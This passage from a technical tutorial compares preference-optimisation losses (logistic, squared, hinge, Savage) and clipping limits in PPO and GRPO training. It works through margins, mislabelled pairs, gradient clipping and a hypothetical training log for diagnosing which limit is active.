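| Exponential | e^−z | 148 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the logistic loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), with a target log-ratio difference of 1/(2τ). This matches the table when β = 2τ.

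The hinge in the table, which also appeared in the rewriting of PPO's clip, is a simplified version of the method in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). *SLiC-HF* applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and adds a supervised term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The preferred response's log-probability must end up at least 1 above the rejected response's. If it starts 3 below, the gap has to move by 4, and if it starts 3 above, the hinge gives no gradient.

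Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. A larger ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones 45% of the time before this training and 83% afterwards. Human raters preferred summaries from a version trained on the model's own ranked samples to those from a 6-billion-parameter PPO-trained model in 66% of comparisons, but the two were about equal when their summaries were the same length.

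When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human-labelled pairs, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspect this happened because other models had written the responses in those pairs. The hinge loss has zero gradient on a pair once the pair reaches the margin, but this doesn't control how the policy behaves on other outputs.

### The best margin when annotators disagree

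If 70% of annotators prefer one response in a pair, the pair's average loss is 0.7 · f(z) + 0.3 · f(−z), because the other 30% of labels reverse the preference and so flip the sign of z.

The slope of the logistic loss is zero when σ(z) = 0.7, so z = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The slope of the squared loss is −1.4(1 − z) + 0.6(1 + z), which is zero at z = 0.4.

When 70% of labels favor one response, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.4z for margins z between −1 and 1, so it falls as the margin grows. Above 1, the majority's labels contribute nothing and the loss is 0.3(1 + z), which rises. The minimum is therefore at the kink, z = 1. With a majority of 51%, the slope is −0.02 just before the kink and 0.49 after it, so the minimum is still at 1.

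| Share preferring the response | Logistic | Squared | Hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 or more | 1 or more |

The hinge loss preserves which response is preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β = 1, and one is preferred in 51% of comparisons. Training gives that response a probability of 0.51 with the logistic loss and 0.73 with the hinge. The squared hinge has the same flat region as the hinge but no kink, and it preserves the strength of the preference, so the information is lost because of the kink rather than the flat region.

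### Unanimous labels

When the labels are unanimous, the loss reduces to f(z). The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimizing it drives the rejected response's probability to zero. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at every positive β, so the KL penalty no longer limits the solution. With the squared loss, β still limits it. If the two responses start out equally likely, the preferred one ends with a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.52 when β = 10.

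Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response and three of them label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. But a neural network also learns from similar pairs, whose labels may conflict, so the 70% calculation can still apply if the network doesn't memorise individual pairs.

Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses, a, b and c, with one label for each pair: a over b, b over c, and a over c. DPO put all its probability on a at every KL coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the coefficient was large. IPO's squared loss can't bring all three margins to 1, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The loss is smallest when the margins are 2/3 for a over b, 2/3 for b over c, and 4/3 for a over c.

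When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with all six losses at β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged on a, while the hinge, squared and squared hinge losses stayed closer to the reference policy. The squared hinge has no corner, so a loss doesn't need one to keep the policy from converging on a, as long as it stops falling at a finite margin.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target margin is relative to the reference policy, so a policy that stops exactly at the target can still rank a pair wrongly. For example, at β = 0.1, reaching a target margin of 1 shifts the gap between the responses' log-probabilities by 10 in favor of the preferred response. If the rejected response started 15 ahead, it is still 5 ahead.

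### Mislabelled pairs

The hinge loss has zero gradient on pairs the policy already ranks correctly by more than the margin. This limits overfitting, since the policy gains nothing from becoming more certain about them. But it also means that late in training, the pairs the policy has learned to rank by that margin no longer contribute to the gradient, which comes only from the pairs that remain.

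Suppose a batch has 95 correctly labelled pairs with margins of 1.2 and five mislabelled pairs with margins of −1.2. With the hinge loss, the total gradient magnitude with respect to the margins is 0 for the correct pairs and 5 for the mislabelled ones. With the logistic loss, the totals are 22 and 3.8.

The effect of mislabelled pairs under the hinge loss depends on how independently the network can learn each pair. If fitting the wrong labels lowers the margins of the correct pairs, those margins soon drop below 1, and the correct pairs, which outnumber the mislabelled ones 19 to 1, produce gradients that oppose the wrong labels. If the network can memorise each mislabelled pair, the hinge loss trains it until the wrong response leads by a margin of 1, then stops, whereas the logistic loss would keep increasing the margin. The hinge loss therefore limits the damage from memorised errors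 but doesn't prevent it.

A loss's behavior at negative margins matters at least as much as its behavior at positive ones. At a margin of −5, the squared loss's gradient is twelve times as large in magnitude as the hinge loss's, so a few badly mislabelled pairs can dominate an update. The Savage loss has almost no gradient for such pairs, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also means the model learns little from pairs that are correctly labelled but difficult.

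A smooth loss can still produce very large gradients. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds a loss from −z · e^(−z), where z is the margin. This function is smooth, has its minimum at z = 1 and flattens out beyond it, but at z = −5 its gradient has a magnitude of about 890.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) give an argument for steep losses in *Mind the Gap*. They consider a model whose margin can't exceed K, trained with a hinge raised to the power k and shifted by a target γ that the model can't reach. If the margin equals K on every pair, their theory guarantees a ranking error of at most (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. With K = 2 and γ = 3, this bound is 0.5 for the plain hinge, 0.25 for the squared hinge and 0.125 for the cubed hinge.

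However, such a model already ranks every pair correctly, so the lower number tightens the guarantee without improving the policy. By the same measure, losses that level off for badly misranked pairs are the worst as γ grows, although Mohri and Zhong note that people often choose such losses in classification because they are robust to wrong labels.

### Clamps that act on one side

The margin is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can grow while both responses become less likely. For example, log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin as 3 and 0. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the two responses but not the probability of either. If both become less likely, the lost probability can go to responses that no annotator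 saw.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a clamp to the logistic loss's margin. With w and l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the new margin is

β · [w − l − λ · max(0, −w)]

The last term is zero unless the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy. If the two responses share most of their text, an update that lowers l by 1 might also lower w by 0.5. The ordinary margin then rises by 0.5β, so the update reduces the DPO loss. Once w is below zero, the clamped margin changes by β(0.5 − 0.5λ), so the same update increases the loss for any λ above 1.

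If the same update lowers w by only 0.1, λ must exceed 9. As with the hinge penalties on limits, the slope must be steep enough to outweigh the gain from crossing the kink at w = 0. Every pair starts at this kink, but the slope the software uses there affects only the first update.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, clamps a baseline instead. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that KTO takes its loss from a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, and doesn't need pairs. Each response is labelled good or bad. The loss is 1 − σ(β(w − b)) for a good response and 1 − σ(β(b − w)) for a bad one, where w is now the log-ratio of that response and the baseline b estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

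A small-batch estimate of that divergence can be negative, so the code replaces negative estimates with zero. This biases the baseline b upward. If the estimates are −2 and 2 with equal probability, their average is 0 before the clamp and 1 after it. The code treats b as a constant, so the clamp's flat region doesn't block any gradient. At β = 0.1, moving b from 0 to 1 changes the gradient for a response with w = 0 by about 0.25%.

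KTO's sigmoid has a larger effect because it flattens in both directions. A good response for which β(w − b) is −5 gets less than 3% of the maximum gradient weight. As with the Savage loss, examples that the policy strongly contradicts have little effect on training.

### Comparing the losses at equal KL distance

One loss can look better than another simply because it moved the policy a different distance from the reference. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the six losses across a range of KL distances. They relabelled a summarisation dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, then trained much smaller policies on it at many values of β, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. They used the same preference model to compare each checkpoint's summaries with those of a fixed strong policy.

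For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence, but the squared and squared hinge losses reached them with β near 1, and the others mostly with β near 10. In a second test, with the original human labels and another language model as judge, the losses again performed about equally well.

These results come from one task and small policies, and pooling many checkpoints into each curve could hide small differences. They still suggest that comparing two losses at the same β mostly measures how strongly each one restrains the policy.

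Neither the corner nor the tail (the loss's behaviour at large margins) changed the best result much. At a fixed, large β, though, the six losses differed in how far the policy moved. The KL divergence was lowest with the squared and squared hinge losses, higher with the hinge, and highest with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

The tail of the loss explains much of that order. Tang and colleagues show that near z = 0, any smooth loss behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. This factor is 1/2 for the logistic loss, so its best β should be about twice that of the squared loss, not ten times. The factor is 1 for the exponential loss, the same as for the squared loss, yet the exponential loss behaved like the logistic one. The tail can explain this, because both losses keep decreasing as z grows, but the shape near zero can't.

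The squared and squared hinge losses gave similar results, so it made little difference whether the loss rose or stayed flat beyond z = 1. The plain hinge is also flat there, but it let the policy move further than the squared hinge did. The difference could come from the plain hinge's corner at z = 1 or from its constant slope below that point, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Even a loss that stops widening the margin at a finite value doesn't limit the KL divergence directly, because it depends only on the responses in the dataset. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the dataset includes only two of three possible responses. Any policy with the right odds between those two minimises the squared loss, even if it gives the third a probability of 0.99. Tang and colleagues found that the KL divergence followed the margins fairly well near the reference policy and less well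 further away.

Some later work varies the target margin from pair to pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO's single target pushes too hard on pairs with a small true difference and too little on pairs with a large one. Mohri and Zhong's SA-DPO keeps the logistic loss but requires a larger margin when two responses differ more in meaning. They report a 58.5% win rate in head-to-head comparisons of generated answers. SA-DPO changes the target but not the shape of the loss, so this result isn't evidence about the effect of the corner or the tail.

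For a dataset with several labels per pair and real disagreement among them, the logistic and squared losses are better than the hinge because they use the strength of each preference. If each pair has one label and training makes many passes over the data, a loss that stops widening the margin at a finite value is safer. The squared hinge uses preference strength and also stops at a finite margin, but it suits noisy labels poorly because it pushes hard on badly misranked pairs. Each loss needs its own search for β, since a value tuned for DPO can be about ten times too large for IPO.

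## Finding which limit is acting in a run

A run usually has several limits at once, and one can keep another from taking effect. If the learning rate is so low that no probability ratio passes 1.1 before the next batch, raising the upper clip bound from 1.2 to 1.28 changes nothing. At a higher learning rate, the same change might matter a great deal.

This probably explains some of the disagreement over whether PPO needs its ratio clip. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that PPO often did about as well without the clip on simulated robots, as long as other features of the standard code, such as reward scaling, stayed on. *Joint action loss for proximal policy optimization* (2023) left those features out and found the clip far better than no clip. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed the ratio, value and gradient clips together,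 and a small learning rate still kept the KL divergence between successive policies about as low as in ordinary PPO. But in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), lowering the learning rate did not reproduce the gains from the ratio clip.

### Clipping the value loss

With V for the critic's new prediction, V_old for the old one and R for the target, the clipped value loss, as *REPLICANT* (2026) gives it, is

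V_clip = V_old + clip(V − V_old, −ε, ε)

loss = ½ · max[(V − R)², (V_clip − R)²]

In the earlier example, with an old prediction of 0.5, a target of 1.0 and ε = 0.2, the clipped error is 0.3 for every prediction above 0.7. The unclipped error is smaller than 0.3 for predictions between 0.7 and 1.3. The loss uses the larger of the two errors, so it is flat over that range. If the target is within ε of the old prediction, the clip never changes the loss.

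According to Engstrom and colleagues, the standard code uses the same ε for the value clip as for the probability ratio. Unlike the ratio, the critic's predictions scale with the reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten makes the value clip ten times tighter relative to the predictions. The clip can then start limiting updates even though ε hasn't changed. A critic whose predictions are 10 too low would need about 50 batches to catch up if it moved only 0.2 per batch.

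Controlled tests give little reason to use value clipping. Engstrom and colleagues trained two simulated robots with all 16 combinations of value clipping, reward scaling, network initialisation and learning-rate decay. The last three clearly affected the final reward, but value clipping did not. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five robot tasks and found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold. In the StarCraft experiments, however, it helped on some maps when combined with the ratio clip, perhaps because the critic's estimates were noisy.

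For language models, Zheng and colleagues found that clipping advantages conflicted with clipping the value loss. Training converged when they combined reward scaling with a value clip, and when they normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages. They advise against mixing such changes, but their PPO-max recipe differs from both setups by combining clipped rewards with a clipped value loss. A sensible default is to leave the value clip off and try it only if the critic is unstable.

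### Clipping the advantage

An engineer can clip the advantage itself, as Zheng and colleagues did, by replacing an extreme value with the nearest bound. The token then keeps a gradient of limited size. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, limit the product of the ratio and the advantage instead. Their method, Advantage Clipped Policy Optimization (ACPO), appeared in September 2026 and maximises the average of

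clip(ρA, −α, α)

There is no outer minimum, so a token has zero gradient whenever ρA is outside the interval. Otherwise its gradient is the unclipped one.

| Advantage | Standard clip removes the gradient at ratios | ACPO with α = 3 removes it at ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 1.2 | above 6 |
| 2.5 | above 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 4 | above 1.2 | above 0.75 |
| −1 | below 0.8 | above 3 |

ACPO gives no gradient to a token with an advantage of 4, even on the first update, when the token's ratio is 1. The earlier argument that ratio clipping does not change the resting points therefore fails for ACPO. Suppose a token's sampled advantage is 9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, so that its average is zero. ACPO with α = 3 removes the gradient from the samples with an advantage of 9. Counting those samples as zero, the average becomes −0.9, and training makes the token less likely.

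With GRPO, the advantage can't reach α at the settings Huang and colleagues published. They used α = 2 with groups of four responses and α = 3 with groups of eight. The largest possible advantage in a group of G responses is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four responses and 2.65 for eight. PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage, which has no such ceiling.

Four models were trained on about 17,400 maths problems. Their scores are average accuracies on four sets of test problems, weighted by the number of problems in each set.

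| Model | PPO | PPO with ACPO | GRPO | GRPO with ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.4 |

ACPO improved all eight comparisons, and on the two largest Qwen3 models it matched PPO's best score in about a fifth of the steps. But each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, and the PPO baseline was sometimes weak. At a learning rate of 0.000001, PPO on Qwen3-1.7B never beat the untrained model's 57.37. Huang and colleagues halved the rate after searching over five values, and PPO then reached the 57.3 in the table, so the 2.4-point gain is over a baseline that had learned almost nothing.

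Huang and colleagues chose a symmetric limit because the largest positive products came from hard prompts and the largest negative ones from easy prompts. They consider prompts of medium difficulty the most useful for training. However, the rule can discard rare successes on hard prompts, which may be most useful to a policy that performs poorly. All their runs also limited the gradient norm to 1. ACPO removes the largest token weights, so it probably makes that limit act less often, but the experiments don't separate the two effects.

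### Clipping the gradient norm

The gradient-norm clip multiplies the gradient g by min(1, c/‖g‖), which shortens gradients longer than the limit c without changing their direction. In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved that with exact gradients, training still reaches the same stationary points if the step size is small enough. The clip slows training only while the gradients are longer than c.

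Clipping noisy gradients can cancel the average step, as in the earlier example with gradients of 3 and −1, or even reverse it. Suppose one sample in ten has a gradient of +10 and the other nine have −1. The average is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1. If the code clips each sample's gradient to size 1 before averaging, the average becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the step points the wrong way and is eight times as long. Reinforcement learning can produce gradients like these when successes are rare and have large advantages.

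Most training code averages the gradients over the batch and then clips the average. This is milder than clipping each sample's gradient, because opposing gradients partly cancel before clipping. The table shows the effect of a limit of 1 on averages over different numbers of samples.

| Samples averaged before clipping | Average step |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −0.10 |
| 16 | +0.03 |
| 64 | +0.10 |

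With 64 samples, the average gradient is rarely longer than 1 and almost all the bias disappears. If large gradients were rarer, removing the bias would require a larger batch.

Koloskova and colleagues show that, in general, clipped gradient descent can settle where the true gradient still has a length of about min(σ, σ²/c), ignoring constant factors. Here σ is the standard deviation of the gradient that enters the clip, and c is the clipping threshold. Averaging B independent samples before clipping divides σ² by B. In the example, the expression falls from 3.3 with one sample to 0.17 with 64. If the code clips each sample separately, as in training that protects the privacy of individual examples, a larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias from clipping. A smaller learning rate doesn't remove the bias either, as their experiments with skewed noise confirmed. Symmetric noise doesn't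 cause this bias.

In related work, Huang and colleagues have since proved that training with exact advantages still converges to the best policy if the algorithm scales down all the advantages at a state by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover noisy advantages or ACPO's own loss, which drops tokens one by one.

These results don't transfer directly to Adam, as Koloskova and colleagues point out. Adam's rescaling largely undoes a clip that shortens every gradient by the same factor, so if the gradient norm is 5 at every step, a limit of 1 barely changes Adam's steps. The clip matters more when norms vary a lot between batches, because it then reduces the influence of some batches relative to others.

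### Do the exact settings matter?

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing the ratio clip's width had little effect on their 7-billion-parameter dialogue model and didn't stabilise training the way a KL penalty did. Runs with different gradient-norm limits were also hard to tell apart. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that clipping the gradient norm helped slightly on robot tasks and that the threshold made little difference. There is no good recent test of the gradient-norm limit. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a limit of 1 throughout.

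Results from recent runs mostly conflict with the 2023 report on the ratio clip. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) removed the clip when training an image generator on three kinds of prompt, and each time training became less stable and ended at a lower reward. DAPO's gains from a wider upper limit suggest that the clip also matters for language models. In the 2023 report, Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and judged runs by training curves rather than test accuracy. Perhaps few of their ratios reached the clip, in which case its width would have made little difference.

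### Reading the log in order

Each limit changes the values that reach the next one. In GRPO, for example, prompts with tied rewards lower both the clip fraction and the gradient norm, even when both clipping thresholds stay the same. An engineer should therefore read the log in the order the code applies the limits.

1. Log the share of rewards at each bound, and keep the raw scores. A share that keeps rising at one end points to the reward bound.
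2. Log the share of prompts with no reward variation, both before and after the bound. Ties in the raw rewards mean that the prompts are too easy or too hard for the policy. Ties that appear only afterwards come from the bound.
3. Log the clip fraction separately for positive and negative advantages, leaving out tokens with zero advantage. Clipping mostly on the positive side while entropy falls points to the upper ratio limit. Clipping mostly on the negative side points to the lower one. Any clipping on a batch's first update means that the ratios didn't start at 1, because of stale data or a software mismatch.
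4. Log entropy and the KL divergence from the reference policy. If the divergence levels off while the other limits are idle, either the KL penalty is balancing the reward or the learning rate is too low. Raise the learning rate in a short trial. If the divergence settles at the same level, the penalty is responsible.
5. Log the gradient norm before and after clipping. Occasional spikes are what the clip is for. The pattern to worry about is one in which the clip mostly shortens batches that contain rare successes, so log the success rate of each batch beside its norm.
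6. If the run has a critic, log the share of its predictions on the flat part of the value loss. A high share together with a large, persistent prediction error points to the value clip.

Reward and training loss alone are poor indicators of how a run is going. Zheng and colleagues learned more from KL divergence, response length and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the policy finds its own text. When their policy collapsed, its perplexity fell and the raw reward scores developed a long tail. If these signs appear while no limit is active, the limits are probably too loose.

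### Relaxing one limit at a time

A log can show that a limit is active but not whether it changes the final policy. You can test that by running the same objective and training code on a problem small enough to solve exactly, such as the earlier example with responses A, B and C, which score 0, 2 and 6.

To find which limit is acting, an experimenter can start with every limit at its usual setting, then relax one at a time by moving it far beyond any value in the log. If relaxing a reward cap of 2 raises C's final probability from about 0.045 to 0.72, its value at the intended optimum, the cap was moving the optimum. If relaxing the ratio clip produces the same final policy sooner, the clip was only slowing training. If the run diverges after a limit is relaxed, that limit was keeping training stable.

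If relaxing a limit changes nothing, the limit may be inactive, or another limit may be masking its effect, so it helps to relax suspected pairs together too. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that varying one choice can mislead when it interacts with others that stay fixed. The learning rate is the fixed choice most likely to cause this problem. Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each of their 16 combinations, but trying even two or three rates per setting would catch the worst cases.

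Comparing settings reliably requires running each one with several seeds. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gap of 1 point would be weak evidence that the settings differ.

The small problem should also include a known error in the reward, so that the comparison measures quality as well as distance from the intended optimum. If C's high score is the error, removing the cap raises the training reward but lowers average quality. On the real task, an engineer can branch from a saved checkpoint, relax the suspected limit and compare the policies' entropy and KL divergence. The engineer also needs scores from people or from a checker not used in training.

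### A hypothetical log

The hypothetical run below uses GRPO with a learned reward model and four responses per prompt. Its limits are a reward cap of 2, ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.28, a KL penalty and a gradient-norm limit of 1. The average reward has levelled off, and the engineer suspects the ratio clip.

| Quantity | Step 50 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at the cap | 4% | 31% | 72% |
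| Prompts with equal raw scores | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts with equal capped rewards | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| Clip fraction, positive advantages | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Clip fraction, negative advantages | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Gradient norm before clipping | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm after clipping | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

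The reward cap is the active limit in this run. The ratio clip removes almost nothing, entropy is steady, and the gradient-norm clip never acts. By step 400, the cap gives all four responses the same reward on nearly half of the prompts, although their raw scores differ. Those prompts no longer push the policy away from the reference, which would also explain why the KL divergence is growing more slowly.

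Whether to raise the cap depends on whether scores above 2 carry information about quality. The engineer collects 200 pairs in which both responses are at the cap but their raw scores differ by at least 1 point, and asks people who can't see the scores to choose the better response. They choose the higher-scoring one in 104 pairs, or 52%. With a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, this is indistinguishable from chance.

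As a second check, the engineer branches from step 200 with caps of 2 and 4, using three seeds for each. The higher cap raises the average raw score from 2.6 to 3.9. But people prefer its answers to those of the step-200 policy only 47% of the time, compared with 51% for the lower cap. The engineer keeps the cap and the ratio clip unchanged and replaces the tied prompts with harder ones. The same log would have been a reason to raise the cap if people had chosen the higher-scoring response in 140 of the 200 pairs and had also preferred the answers from the higher cap.
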